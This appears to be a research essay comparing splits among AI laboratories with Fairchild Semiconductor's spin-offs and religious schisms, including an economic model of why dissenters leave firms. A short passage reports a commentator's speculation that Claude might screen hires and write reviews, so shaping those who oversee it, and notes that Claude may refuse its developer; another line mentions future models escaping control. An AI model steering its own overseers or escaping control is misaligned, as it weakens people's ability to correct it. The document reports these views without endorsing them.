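# Chip company spin-offs and religious schisms as comparisons for the splitting of AI laboratories

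## The question and the two comparisons

Several of the companies that train the most capable AI models began when people left an earlier AI laboratory or set out to correct one. Some founders said the existing laboratory was rushing, and others said no single company should hold the technology. They asked staff, investors and governments to trust the new laboratory because of those reasons, so it matters whether the laboratory keeps acting on them. When people leave an AI laboratory to build a better one, does the new one end up like the old one?

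Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in September 2010, according to R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026), and Google bought it in 2014. OpenAI was founded in 2015 as a non-profit rival to Google. Former OpenAI staff started Anthropic in 2021. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, left in May 2024 and set up Safe Superintelligence a month later. Mira Murati, whom OpenAI's board had briefly made chief executive, left that September and announced Thinking Machines Lab in 2025, according to Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025).

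The repeated splits were already a joke by June 2024. That month, Simon Willison's weblog quoted the columnist Matt Levine, who observed that OpenAI had set out to build artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can) safely and away from commercial pressure. Levine added that every so often it produces a new firm with the same mission, "free of the commercial pressures at OpenAI".

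A splinter laboratory is an AI laboratory founded by people who left an earlier one or who expressly meant to correct it. The organisation they left or meant to correct is its parent. To understand what becomes of splinters, writers have compared them with two older groups, the chip companies of Silicon Valley and the churches that split over doctrine.

### OpenAI as a new Fairchild

In 1957 eight engineers left William Shockley's semiconductor company in California and founded Fairchild Semiconductor. Fairchild employees later left to found other companies, including Intel. The Computer History Museum traces hundreds of companies back to Fairchild and cites an estimate that the surviving ones are together worth more than $2 trillion. Fairchild's own market value never exceeded $2.5 billion.

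Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, applied this history to OpenAI in November 2023 in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, under the title *Not much is changing, a lot is changing*. OpenAI's board had just fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft had announced that Altman and much of the staff would join it. Mollick forecast an exodus "at the level of Fairchild and PayPal". He also counted two earlier "Fairchild moments" in the field: the departure from Google of everyone who wrote the 2017 paper behind today's language models, and the quarrels at OpenAI that led to Anthropic. He argued that many new firms would form, that funders were already lining up, and that the field would accelerate. He did not discuss whether the new firms would resemble OpenAI.

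Altman returned to OpenAI within days, so the exodus did not happen as Mollick had described it. OpenAI alumni still founded start-ups, but over a longer period, and *The OpenAI mafia* (Rollet and Davis, 2026) lists 18 of them. It compares the founders to the "PayPal mafia", the early PayPal employees who went on to firms such as Tesla and YouTube. This comparison is looser than the one with Fairchild. YouTube and PayPal do different things, so there is little reason to ask whether one came to resemble the other. Some OpenAI alumni have likewise moved into neighbouring fields. Periodic Labs applies AI to science, and Worktrace AI watches office workers to automate what they do.

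The term "spin-off" is therefore most useful in its narrow sense of a firm whose founders previously worked for another firm in the same industry. In finance the word usually means a division that a company hands to its shareholders, but Fairchild's founders left without Shockley's approval. Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab are all spin-offs of OpenAI in the narrow sense. OpenAI fits less neatly, since its founders came from several places and meant to correct Google more than to leave it.

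### Schisms, sects and a monastery

Fortune (2024) used the word "schism" for the tension between OpenAI's non-profit roots and its turn toward business, in an article on the departures that had left the company with three of its 11 founders. In church history, a schism occurs when part of a religious body leaves and sets up a rival one. By that standard, OpenAI's internal quarrel became a schism only where the people who lost it left and founded rival organisations.

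*Hot take*, a post from about May 2024 on LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI safety movement debates, used the religious comparison to accuse the movement of repeatedly breaking into sects, each guarding its own level of purity. It cited the founding of Anthropic, Paul Christiano's exit from OpenAI to form METR (a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities), and the resignation of Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI. The post argued that purists who leave lose the computing power and inside influence they need to make anything safer. It predicted that Anthropic would "lose relevance", because it would never match the computing power of OpenAI or DeepMind and investors then valued it at about a fifth of OpenAI. Readers objected that an outsider can sometimes influence a laboratory more than one employee among many can, and a DeepMind employee replied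 that METR had influenced them.

The forecast was wrong. By March 2026 Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $19 billion, against OpenAI's $25 billion, according to *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* (Goldman, 2026). But the post also guessed that Anthropic's founders would talk themselves out of their commitments once those commitments began to constrain them, and this guess has held up better. In February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to stop training stronger models if their abilities exceeded its means of controlling them, according to Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* (2026).

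The best-known religious description of Anthropic comes from an OpenAI employee who posts as roon. Zvi Mowshowitz's *What is Anthropic?* recorded the exchange in early May 2026. Roon wrote that Anthropic "loves and worships" its model, Claude, and is "a monastery, a commercial-religious institution". Anthropic's published constitution for Claude lets the model refuse the company as a conscientious objector. Roon guessed that Claude would also come to help screen applicants and write performance reviews, and so would begin to choose the people who shape it. Roon argued that OpenAI builds GPT as a tool, which inspires no such devotion. The warning was that Claude's power could become a single point of failure, though roon allowed that the same thing is partly true of OpenAI.

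Anthropic's staff disputed the description. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character, said the company's approach came from concern about how traits generalise when a developer trains a model to think of itself as a tool. Her colleague Jeremy, who had grown up in what he called a "culty environment", said that monasteries do not staff a department to catch God lying. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research group Redwood Research, found the description fairly accurate and the relationship scary, and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, agreed. Roon conceded having used some poetic licence and "quite a low bar" for what counts as worship.

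Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* (2026) quotes Joshua Achiam, also of OpenAI, presenting the contrast as a vote: "Should a loving ensouled machine God watch over humanity? Vote Anthropic." He said those who want humanity to hold the tools of its own progress should vote OpenAI.

Both men work for the parent lab, and established bodies have long been quick to call the people who left them fanatics. That is a reason to discount the tone of their remarks but not the substance, which Shlegeris and Habryka accepted despite having no company to defend. A larger problem for forecasting is that roon described a difference as it stood in 2026, without discussing the break with OpenAI or whether the difference would last. Even the monastery image doesn't suggest a split, since a monastery ordinarily belongs to the church it stands apart from.

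### What sociologists mean by church and sect

Sociologists of religion use "church" and "sect" as technical terms, which makes the religious comparison somewhat more precise. *Church-Sect Theory*, William Swatos's entry in the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society, traces this usage to Max Weber, who distinguished a church, which people are born into, from a sect, which they choose to join. Weber's test doesn't help with AI laboratories, because everyone who works at one chose to. The theologian Ernst Troeltsch instead classified groups by how far they compromise with the world. This made the distinction harder to apply, because a group's members and its critics seldom agree on what counts as compromise.

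H. Richard Niebuhr changed the scheme again in 1929 by treating church and sect as the two ends of a line along which groups move. Most modern discussion of sects turning into churches goes back to this change. In work from 1957 to 1971, Benton Johnson reduced the distinction to a single variable, a group's acceptance or rejection of the society around it. Johnson's version is the easiest to apply to other cases. As sociological types, a church is a religious group that accepts the society around it, while a sect rejects much of that society and asks more of its members.

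Swatos reports that critics have called the whole scheme vague, untestable and tied to particular times and places. The criticism is fair when scholars use the scheme to sort groups into more and more types (one version has six). Comparing a group with its earlier self is a more modest use, and Johnson's single variable is enough for that.

For a laboratory, the surrounding society consists mostly of investors, customers, governments and rival laboratories, and a company can take a different stance toward each, as Anthropic did in early 2026. It refused to let the US Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Trump administration put it on a national security blacklist, while OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic's refusal was sect-like, and the company was seriously penalized for it. But at about the same time, Anthropic loosened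 its training pledge and publicly explained the change as a response to competitive pressure.

### Why neither comparison settles the matter

It would be convenient if chip history pointed to one answer and church history to the other. Each contains both.

A spin-off starts out similar to its parent because its founders bring the skills they learned there, and often the habits too. The Computer History Museum, for example, traces Silicon Valley's flat hierarchies and informal offices back to Fairchild's management. But people rarely give up a good job to do the same thing elsewhere. Axios found that many of the recent breakaways from AI companies concentrate on areas their founders thought the parent had neglected. Whether we expect the firms to stay similar or grow apart therefore depends on how much weight we give to the inherited skills and how much to the motive for leaving.

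In a schism, the difference comes before the split and is public, often set out in a written protest. But the standard theory holds that successful sects drift back toward the kind of church they left. So the same history supports a forecast that a breakaway group will stay different in its early years and, if it prospers, later come to resemble the kind of organization it left.

The two histories also differ in what would count as failure. A chip company that abandons its founding idea can still satisfy its owners by making money from another one, but a sect that gives up its founding doctrine has lost its reason to exist separately, even if it has many members. Both standards apply to a splinter laboratory, because it must sell a product and has also said publicly that it left on principle.

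A third explanation, competition, does not depend on ancestry. Vox's article argues that without government regulation, competition may narrow the differences between Anthropic and its rivals. Goldman describes similar pressure on Anthropic, which revised its safety rules, and on OpenAI, which removed an explicit ban on military uses in 2024 and shifted its attention from safety research to products. If the same customers and the same race push every laboratory toward the same conduct, a splinter will come to resemble its parent for the same reason it resembles every other laboratory. Either comparison is useful only if it explains something that competition does not, such as which features converge first or why some breakaways stay different.

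### Five questions and four outcomes

The same five questions fit a chip firm, a Presbyterian church and an AI laboratory.

1. Did the new body keep its position on the disputed point? The disputed point is the belief or policy that the founders gave as their reason for leaving. Conviction and conduct can come apart here. Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September 2026 after working at both OpenAI and Anthropic, told the public that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed the stakes, whereas Anthropic's staff understood them and were still "locked in a race to get there first", as Fortune (September 2026) reported. By that account the belief survived and the behaviour did not differ much. A sound answer has to look at both.
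2. Did its funding become like the parent's? Money brings people whom the founders must satisfy. By late 2025 Anthropic had large investments from Google and Amazon and a new commitment from Microsoft, OpenAI's own long-standing backer.
3. Did its working methods become like the parent's? For churches this covers worship and the training of ministers. For laboratories it covers how they train and release models, and what they put in a safety framework, meaning a laboratory's published rules for testing its models for dangerous abilities and for what it does when it finds them.
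4. Did its government become like the parent's? The test is who can overrule or dismiss the leaders, and whether they ever do. OpenAI's non-profit board used that power in November 2023 and could not make it stick.
5. Did people move back? Fortune (January 2026) reported that Barret Zoph and other Thinking Machines staff were going to OpenAI. In Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), Lilian Weng was the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year, reportedly also for OpenAI. Traffic runs the other way as well, since Leike went from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024. In an industry that hires from one small pool of researchers, a few returns prove little, and the thing to look for is a founder going back.

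The answers point to one of four outcomes. The first is convergence, in which the new body and its parent grow more alike, whichever of them moves. The parent can move too. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some model work over safety concerns in August 2026, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were strong enough to make a slowdown unnecessary. OpenAI, the parent, took the more cautious step, and the article describes the two companies as diverging. A new body and its parent can therefore remain different while swapping positions, so the second outcome, lasting difference, also requires that the new body still hold the position its founders left for.

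In reabsorption, the new body or its founders return to the parent or join another established body. Axios expected something like this for AI start-ups that run short of money, since the giants have the means and the incentive to buy them and bring former employees' ideas back in-house. In a collapse, the new body closes and no established body takes it over.

Some cases will fit more than one of these categories. Co-founders can return to the parent while the company they started carries on, and a body that has already converged with its parent is easier to take back. Outcomes are also harder to judge for the laboratories, because the chip companies and churches have had decades or centuries to develop, whereas Anthropic is five years old and Safe Superintelligence two. A laboratory that still looks distinct in 2026 should be compared with a church or chip firm at the same age.

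## Eight engineers leave Shockley in 1957, and a model of why people leave

Most of the eight people who founded Fairchild Semiconductor joined William Shockley's laboratory in 1956. They left in 1957, and by 1959 their firm had the invention that made it famous. These events took about as long as a young AI laboratory has existed, and some of the people involved later wrote accounts of them.

### The laboratory and the four-layer diode

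Shockley shared the 1956 Nobel Prize in Physics for the invention of the transistor, a small device that switches or amplifies an electric current. The work took place at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. By 1955 Shockley wanted a company of his own, and Arnold Beckman, who ran an instrument maker in Southern California, agreed to fund one as a division of his firm. The historian Michael Riordan, in The Electrochemical Society Interface (2007), quotes the purposes they agreed on, which included "the development of automatic means for production of diffused-base transistors". In diffusion, workers heat a silicon wafer in a furnace until atoms of another element soak a tiny distance into its surface, forming thin layers that make a good transistor.

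Shockley first tried to hire colleagues from Bell Labs, but they declined. He then recruited young scientists from around the country, nearly all of them new to semiconductors. The main exception was Robert Noyce, a physicist with some years of experience with transistors. Gordon Moore, a chemist, was employee number 18.

Everyone agreed that Shockley understood semiconductors. Moore recalls in *The Accidental Entrepreneur* that one colleague claimed Shockley could see electrons. But he managed his company badly. He ordered a group of scientists with doctorates to set up a production line and work on it themselves, although the product was still in early development. When the staff said they would like to publish papers, he went home, worked out the theory of an effect overnight, and told them to flesh it out and put their names on it. After a minor problem in the company, he decided that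 the entire staff should take lie detector tests, which Moore calls the beginning of the end for morale.

The laboratory was also drifting away from its purpose. At Bell Labs Shockley had conceived another device, the four-layer diode, a two-terminal switch that blocks current until the voltage across it reaches a threshold. He moved more and more of the company's effort to the diode and put part of the work in a secret group, which annoyed the people outside it. According to EEJournal (2018), Shockley was betting that AT&T's manufacturing arm would buy the diodes in huge quantities to replace mechanical relays in telephone exchanges. Riordan thinks we can only guess at the reasons for the shift, but he points out that Shockley's research director at Bell Labs had stressed the need for such a switch to him two decades earlier.

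The diode was very hard to make. Workers had to polish a wafer until its two faces were exactly parallel, then diffuse impurities into both faces at once. If the faces were slightly off, the impurities reached uneven depths and the threshold voltage varied from one diode to the next. On the technical side, Noyce, Moore and others argued that a young company should sell a three-layer device such as the transistor first and attempt the four-layer diode afterwards, though they did not call the diode a bad idea.

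### From Beckman to Fairchild Camera

In mid-May 1957 Beckman came to discuss the division's problems and asked Shockley to control expenses. Shockley stormed out, shouting that he could take the group and find support anywhere else, but nobody followed him.

A group of the staff then went to Beckman behind Shockley's back. Over a series of dinners they tried to work out a position, perhaps a professorship at Stanford, in which Shockley could go on giving technical advice without managing anyone. Don Hoefler, who wrote a newspaper series on the Bay Area's chip firms in the early 1970s, reported that Beckman was willing but Shockley had a veto and used it. Moore, a member of the group, recalled that Beckman took advice from elsewhere, decided he could not do this to Shockley, and told them that Shockley was in charge. Moore's account is first-hand and probably more reliable. Either way, the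 group felt it had damaged its relations with Shockley beyond repair.

One of the eight then wrote to a friend at Hayden, Stone, a New York investment bank, to ask whether some employer might hire them all together. Two bankers, Bud Coyle and Arthur Rock, flew out and told them to set up their own firm instead. The group went through the New York Stock Exchange listings and picked 30-odd companies that might back them. Every one refused without a meeting. Then the bankers happened to meet Sherman Fairchild, an inventor who loved new technology and whose company, Fairchild Camera and Instrument, made aerial cameras on Long Island.

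Fairchild Camera put up $1.38 million, and each of the eight added $500, about a month's salary. Nuttall, in *Silicon Valley's founding fathers*, describes the money as a loan with an option to buy the new firm for $3 million. Abort Retry Fail's *Fairchild Semiconductor* reports that a trust also gave Fairchild Camera a majority of the votes from the start. The eight resigned on 18 September 1957 and signed with their backers the next day.

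### What the eight did next

They set up about a mile from Shockley's building. Asked in *Gordon E. Moore and Jay T. Last* (Moore and Last, 2006) whether the group had debated its main technical choices that autumn, Jay Last, another of the eight, said they had pretty much assumed them. They would use diffusion, as they had at Shockley's. The newer gamble was photolithography, or printing a pattern on the wafer with light and etching along it. They planned to repeat this for each layer of the transistor.

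They also took knowledge with them. In December 1956 Shockley had received an advance copy of a Bell Labs paper that showed how a layer of silicon dioxide could protect a wafer and control diffusion, and he passed it around his staff. The paper came out in September 1957, just as the eight were leaving, so they had a head start of most of a year on other firms.

Fairchild's first product was a silicon transistor for IBM. The company delivered 100 of them in August 1958 at $150 each, according to Scientific American, and its sales that year passed $500,000. The people who had stayed with Shockley were still struggling to make diodes.

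But the transistors had a fault. Fairchild's workers etched away the silicon around each one to leave a small flat-topped hill, or mesa, which exposed the junctions, the sensitive boundaries between layers. A loose speck of metal inside the can could land on a junction and ruin it, and engineers could trigger the failure by tapping the can with a pencil. Jean Hoerni, the group's theorist, had already written down a cure on 1 December 1957, about ten weeks after the break with Shockley. He proposed leaving the oxide layer on top of the junctions instead of stripping it off. Bell Labs regarded that oxide as dirty, and nobody had tried it. Fairchild couldn't try it at first either. The design needed four aligned masks, and Moore (1998) explains in *The Role of Fairchild in Silicon Technology in the Early Days of "Silicon Valley"* that the company's equipment made them in sets of three.

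In March 1959, Hoerni used an extra mask that Last had made to produce a working version of the planar process, named for the flat surface it leaves. Noyce had begun building on Hoerni's idea in January, nine days after Hoerni wrote it up for Fairchild's patent attorney. He saw that metal lines laid over the oxide could join several transistors on one piece of silicon, which led to the practical integrated circuit. According to Laws's *Fairchild Semiconductor* (2017), Fairchild was the largest American producer of high-performance silicon transistors by the end of 1961.

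The eight had not quarrelled with Shockley about any of this. The biggest technical difference between the two firms came from an idea that Hoerni wrote down after the split, drawing on oxide work he had first read about while working for Shockley.

### The five questions for Fairchild

Fairchild kept completely to the eight's position in the dispute over which device to make. They had wanted to make silicon transistors at once, and within a year they were selling them. They had also wanted a different kind of manager, and their first step was to hire one from outside, Ed Baldwin of Hughes Aircraft, because Shockley had taught them that none of them knew how to run a company.

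The eight's funding resembled Shockley's from the beginning, since both depended on one established company with its main business elsewhere. In 1959 Fairchild Camera used its option to buy the whole firm, so two years after leaving one corporate owner the eight were working for another. Abort Retry Fail puts each founder's gain at about $300,000, while Noyce told Hoefler that his own total came to $240,000.

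Fairchild kept some of the working methods of Shockley's laboratory and changed others. It kept the diffusion furnaces and home-made equipment. But Baldwin separated manufacturing from research and made the scientists write down every step of their processes, roughly the opposite of Shockley's practice of having people with doctorates run the production line. Fairchild then developed the planar process, which Shockley's laboratory never did.

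The eight ran Fairchild day to day, but the owner in New York could overrule them. By Moore's account, Beckman had held much the same power over Shockley and had declined to use it. In March 1959 Baldwin left Fairchild with ten people to found a competitor, Rheem Semiconductor. Fairchild sued, claiming among other things that they had taken its process manual. One of the Rheem people told Hoefler that the eight's own exit from Shockley's company had weakened Fairchild's case in court. Rheem settled for $70,000 and a promise not to use one of Fairchild's processing steps.

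Nuttall traces the later careers of all eight, and none of them returned to Shockley. Instead, people moved from Shockley to Fairchild, including David Allison, who became one of Fairchild's key people in diffusion. Moore said Allison would probably have been a ninth founder if he had not been in Canada on the day of the planning meeting.

Fairchild therefore continued to differ from its parent on the disputed point, although its funding and ultimate control resembled the parent's almost at once. The difference ended only because the parent failed. Shockley's laboratory never mass-produced a silicon transistor and found few buyers for the diode, according to IEEE Region 8. Beckman sold the laboratory in 1960, and its last owner shut it down in 1968. The case is weak evidence on whether a parent and a breakaway grow alike over decades, because little of the parent was left to compare by the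 end of the first decade.

### Disagreement as a reason for leaving

The economists Steven Klepper and Peter Thompson tried to explain departures like this one. *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs*, their 2009 working paper, which was published in a journal in 2010, collects the stories of leading spin-offs in cars, chips and lasers. It lists the Shockley case under both "strategic disagreement" and "management conflict", and describes similar quarrels at other firms. In 1906 the sales chief and the chief engineer of Olds Motor Works left because its owners had withdrawn support at the last minute for a new four-cylinder car. In lasers, a research manager left Spectra-Physics because it had decided against miniaturising one of its products. The firm he started made the lasers that led to hand-held scanners.

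*Spinoff Entry in High-tech Industries* (Klepper and Thompson, 2005), a separate paper with a different model, criticizes three earlier explanations economists had given. The first is that employees hide a valuable discovery from their employer and leave to exploit it, but in many leading cases the employer knew what the idea was and turned it down. The second is that firms reject ideas that would eat into their existing sales. Klepper and Thompson replied that employees could understand that reason and wouldn't be so frustrated by it. The third is that employees learn the trade and then start their own firms. If so, the new firms should do much the same as the old ones, but many pursued exactly what the old firm had refused.

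One weakness of their evidence is that it comes from histories and the founders' own testimony, and covers the most successful spin-offs. Founders have good reason to remember their departures as disagreements over ideas, and people who left over ideas that proved worthless are seldom in the sample. Even in the Shockley case, disagreements over ideas are hard to separate from complaints about management. When the eight went to Beckman, they asked to keep Shockley's technical insight and lose the rest, which suggests that the lie detector tests mattered at least as much as the dispute over the diode.

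### The model

The economists Robert Aumann, John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed that rational people who start from common assumptions and keep telling each other their conclusions should end up agreeing. Klepper and Thompson therefore had to explain why colleagues who talk every day might still disagree. They assumed that one manager has better evidence than the others and that the others don't realise it.

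In the model a firm must choose a strategy, which the authors treat as a single number. Somewhere there is a best value, the target, and the firm loses value with the square of its distance from it. Nobody knows the target. All the managers begin with the same best guess, and in every period each of them receives a signal, a noisy piece of evidence about where the target lies. They report their views honestly, and the firm adopts a weighted average of them. The better-informed manager, or dissenter, counts his or her own evidence more heavily than the colleagues do, and so prefers a different strategy. The difference between that preferred strategy and the firm's is *D*:

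*D* = (1 − *w*) × [*Vt* / (*n*(*S* + *Vt*))] × (*L* − 1) × (dissenter's average signal − colleagues' average signal)

*L* = *n* / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *a*) + 1)

The symbols mean the following.

- *V* is the variance of the managers' starting belief, in other words how unsure they are before they see any evidence.
- *S* is the variance of one signal, or how noisy a single piece of evidence is.
- *t* is the number of periods that have passed.
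- *n* is the number of managers.
- *w* is the dissenter's weight in the firm's decisions, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (in sole charge).
- *a* is the dissenter's advantage. With *a* = 0.4, the dissenter's signals have only 60% of the variance of the colleagues' signals, and the dissenter's starting uncertainty is smaller in the same proportion.
- *L* is how heavily the dissenter counts his or her own signals, compared with the equal weight that the colleagues give everyone's.

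The dissenter expects the firm to lose *D*² in value by choosing the wrong strategy, and leaves as soon as *D*² reaches *k*, the cost of starting a new firm. A dissenter in sole charge (*w* = 1) never disagrees with the firm, because the dissenter sets the strategy. With no advantage (*a* = 0), *L* equals 1 and *D* is zero whatever the signals are.

Klepper and Thompson drew some of their graphs with *n* = 5, *V* = *S* = 100, *a* = 0.4, *w* = 0.2 and *k* = 1. With those values, *L* is 5 / 3.4, or about 1.47. After one period the bracket is 100 / (5 × 200) = 0.1, so *D* is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.47, or about 0.038, times the gap between the two average signals. If the gap is 30, *D* is about 1.13, its square is more than 1, and the dissenter leaves. If the gap is 20, *D* is about 0.75 and the dissenter stays. The break-even gap is a little under 27. With these values, a gap that large occurs by chance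 in the first period in only about one in 250 firms, so most disagreements end without anyone leaving.

A change in *w*, the dissenter's influence, can be enough to make them leave. At a gap of 25, the dissenter in this example stays, with *D* at about 0.94. If *w* falls to zero, *D* rises to about 1.18 and the dissenter leaves. Klepper and Thompson use this effect to explain why departures cluster around takeovers and new chief executives. It also fits Shockley's laboratory, where the eight tried to gain some say over the company through the dinners with Beckman and gave up when they learned they would have none.

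Other parts of the case fit the model less well. In the model, the dissenter compares two numbers and starts a firm, but the eight first looked for an employer that would hire them together, and they considered founding a company only after two bankers suggested it. The model also requires outsiders who judge the idea better than the firm does, but more than 30 companies turned the group down before a chance meeting led to one that accepted.

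### What evidence does to a disagreement

Time affects *D* in two opposing ways. As evidence accumulates, managers rely on it more and on their starting guess less, so any difference between their signals counts for more. But the averages of those signals also converge on the true target, so the gap between them shrinks. The first effect is stronger early on and the second is stronger later, so the chance that a firm loses its dissenter rises and then falls as the firm ages. Studies of the car, laser and chip industries and of law firms found the same pattern, with a peak at about age 14.

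Klepper and Thompson's model ends when people leave. They don't derive what happens to the disagreement afterwards, but it can be inferred from the model's updating rule. Suppose two people start with different beliefs about the same target, each with variance *V*, and then see the same signals. After *t* signals, the distance between their beliefs is the original distance multiplied by *S* / (*S* + *Vt*), where *S* is the variance of the noise in each signal.

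Suppose they begin 10 apart with *V* = 100. If each signal is fairly clear, with *S* = 100, nine signals multiply the distance by 100 / 1,000 and leave them 1 apart. If each signal is very noisy, with *S* = 10,000, nine signals multiply the distance by 10,000 / 10,900 and leave them about 9.2 apart.

So whether a dispute fades after a split should depend on whether evidence can settle it. In 1958, it quickly became clear whether customers would buy a silicon transistor. An AI laboratory likewise learns within months whether a new training method works. Evidence about whether a much more capable future model would escape its makers' control is scarcer and far noisier, so people who split over that question could disagree in good faith for a long time. It's hard to say what would even count as evidence in a dispute over how God wants a church governed.

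However, Klepper and Thompson show that *S* affects when a dissenter leaves but not whether they ever do. Noisier evidence delays a split without making it less likely.

The inference also depends on both sides looking for the same target and agreeing on how much weight a signal deserves. People who want different things can keep seeing the same evidence without moving closer to agreement. Some people also don't respond to evidence as the formula requires. Fairchild's sales in 1958 were a very clear signal. Buyers and investors responded to it, but Shockley's laboratory kept working on its diodes and lost its owner before changing course.

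Klepper and Thompson's model assumes that the best strategy never changes. They acknowledge this as a limitation, because the model's prediction that departures become rarer as firms age depends on it. In a fast-moving industry the best strategy keeps shifting, so old signals lose their value and settled arguments can reopen. The model also assumes that managers never exaggerate to get their way. It finds that spin-offs outperform their parents, but Klepper and Thompson admit this result is nearly built in, because the model assumes that the person who leaves has the better evidence.

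The model leaves out imitation and competition between firms after the split, both of which were strong in the chip industry. This is its most serious omission for the question of whether a breakaway comes to resemble its parent. All the major manufacturers licensed Fairchild's planar process, so even firms that had taken no side in Shockley's quarrel with his staff ended up making chips by the method Hoerni sketched that December.

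## The companies founded out of Fairchild, 1961 to 1986

In 1961 Jay Last, Jean Hoerni and Eugene Kleiner, three of the eight who had left Shockley to found Fairchild, left Fairchild to start Amelco. Their money came from Teledyne, a company that used chips in its own products. Other Fairchild researchers, who had worked on the first integrated circuits, started Signetics with money from investment banks.

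Both groups thought Fairchild was neglecting the integrated circuit, which Noyce had conceived there only two years before. According to Klepper's *Silicon Valley* (2007), Fairchild held back because the early circuits performed worse than ones wired together from separate parts, and because it was afraid of competing with its own customers, who built circuits themselves. Klepper and Thompson add that Moore, then head of research, had not seen how much the new circuits could do.

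When Amelco and Signetics succeeded, Fairchild changed its mind and put more work into integrated circuits. By 1966 it held an estimated 30% of that market. The founders of the two companies had been right, but within about five years their position no longer set them apart from Fairchild.

### Stock options, factories and a new boss

The departures later in the decade had more to do with how Fairchild was run. Its New York owner, Fairchild Camera, gave even the leading managers only meagre stock options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. Charles Sporck, the head of production, left for this reason in 1967 to join National Semiconductor. National was an existing Connecticut firm that was struggling, and it hired him to rebuild the business in California. It gave the incoming managers a share of the ownership.

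Intel's founders left Fairchild over the link between research and production. *The Nature, Sources, and Consequences of Firm Differences* (Holbrook, Cohen and colleagues, 2000) describes how that link worked at Fairchild in 1960. The laboratory employed 400 researchers, mostly in groups that each dealt with one part of the production process, so a problem in the factory quickly reached someone who could work on it. Under Noyce's rule, called the theory of least knowledge, researchers first tried an educated guess and studied a problem further only if the guess failed.

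As Fairchild grew, it put its factories far from the laboratory, in places where workers were cheaper and easier to find, and research became more of an end in itself. The company led the industry in research on metal-oxide-semiconductor (MOS) transistors but could not turn that research into products. These transistors were slow and unstable at first, but they could be packed much more densely onto a chip. Moore and Noyce left in 1968 to found Intel with venture capital. They allowed research only on the factory floor, which made Intel more like the Fairchild of 1960 than Fairchild itself was by then.

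Fairchild replaced Noyce with Lester Hogan of Motorola, who had reorganised Motorola's chip business along the lines of early Fairchild. But Hogan also brought in new managers, and Jerry Sanders, the head of marketing, clashed with him and left to start AMD in 1969 with about $100,000. For AMD, Klepper lists only a conflict with the new management and no dispute over products.

Fairchild's sales kept growing through the 1970s, but it lagged in profits and new products. Schlumberger, a French oil services company, bought it in 1979 and installed managers who knew little about chips. Wilf Corrigan, Fairchild's chief executive, disagreed with the new owner's direction and founded LSI Logic in 1980. LSI Logic made custom chips, a market Fairchild had entered earlier and then given up.

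Schlumberger could not reverse the decline, and in 1987 it sold Fairchild to National, the company that Sporck had left Fairchild to rebuild. According to the Computer History Museum, National sold some older product lines in 1997 to a group of managers in Maine, who revived the Fairchild name and ran the firm until ON Semiconductor bought it in 2016.

Klepper's market share figures for the leading North American firms that sold chips to others show how the companies descended from Fairchild overtook it. All figures are percentages.

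| Company | 1966 | 1975 | 1980 | 1985 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairchild | 13 | 9 | 7 | 5 | part of National |
| Signetics | no figure | 5 | 6 | 5 | no figure |
| National | not yet rebuilt | 10 | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| Intel | not yet founded | 7 | 10 | 10 | 17 |
| AMD | not yet founded | 2 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| LSI Logic | not yet founded | not yet founded | no figure | 2 | 3 |

### How often chip firms produced new ones

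These were the most famous departures and may not be typical, so Klepper also counted the ordinary ones. A consulting firm, Integrated Circuit Engineering, published an annual list of the larger North American companies that sold chips to others, and 101 of those companies had entered the business by 1986. Klepper traced the origins of 92 of them, using a genealogy of Silicon Valley chip firms compiled by the trade body SEMI and other sources for firms elsewhere. Klepper treated the previous employer of the first founder listed in the genealogy as the spin-off's parent.

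The genealogy also included small Silicon Valley firms that never appeared on the consultants' list. In all, Klepper found 91 spin-offs from 27 parents. Fairchild produced 24 of them, National nine, Intel six and Signetics five.

Klepper compared strong firms with weak ones by dividing the number of spin-offs by the number of years the parents had been making chips. Companies that ranked among the top 20 in at least one year produced 73 spin-offs in a combined 695 years, or 0.105 a year per firm. The rest produced 18 in 510 years, or 0.035 a year. Fairchild accounts for much of the gap, but without it the rate for top-20 firms is still about 0.074, twice that of the others.

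The top-20 firms were also more than ten times larger on average, so they produced fewer spin-offs relative to their size than the small firms did. Klepper doubted that size was the right measure, because founders were usually senior people and a firm ten times larger does not have ten times as many of them.

The spin-offs of strong firms also seemed to do better. Of the 73 that came out of top-20 firms, 19 (26%) reached the top 20 themselves, compared with two of the 18 (11%) from other firms. The difference was not statistically significant, and one more success among the 18 would have raised their rate to 17%. Klepper put more weight on the fact that the founders of both exceptions had worked at a top-20 firm earlier in their careers, which made experience at a leading firm look almost like a requirement for founding another. This is less striking because 43 of the 99 firms with known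 dates reached the top 20 at some point, and those firms employed most of the people in the industry.

Klepper's figures show that strong firms tended to produce strong spin-offs, but not whether the spin-offs resembled their parents. A spin-off can reach the top 20 by copying its parent or by doing something its parent refused to do.

### What a spin-off inherits

Researchers have studied inheritance more closely in other industries. In *Entry by Spinoffs*, Klepper and Sleeper (2005) concluded from data on every company that entered the laser industry up to 1994 that spin-offs inherit knowledge from their parents that shapes them at birth. In *Knowledge Transfer Through Inheritance*, Agarwal, Echambadi and colleagues (2004) similarly found that, among disk drive makers between 1977 and 1997, spin-offs knew more if their parents had known more when the employees left.

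Agarwal and colleagues also found that companies strong in both technology and getting to market early had fewer employees leave to found their own companies than those strong in only one. In 1968 Fairchild was strong in only one, with the best MOS research in the industry but almost no MOS products.

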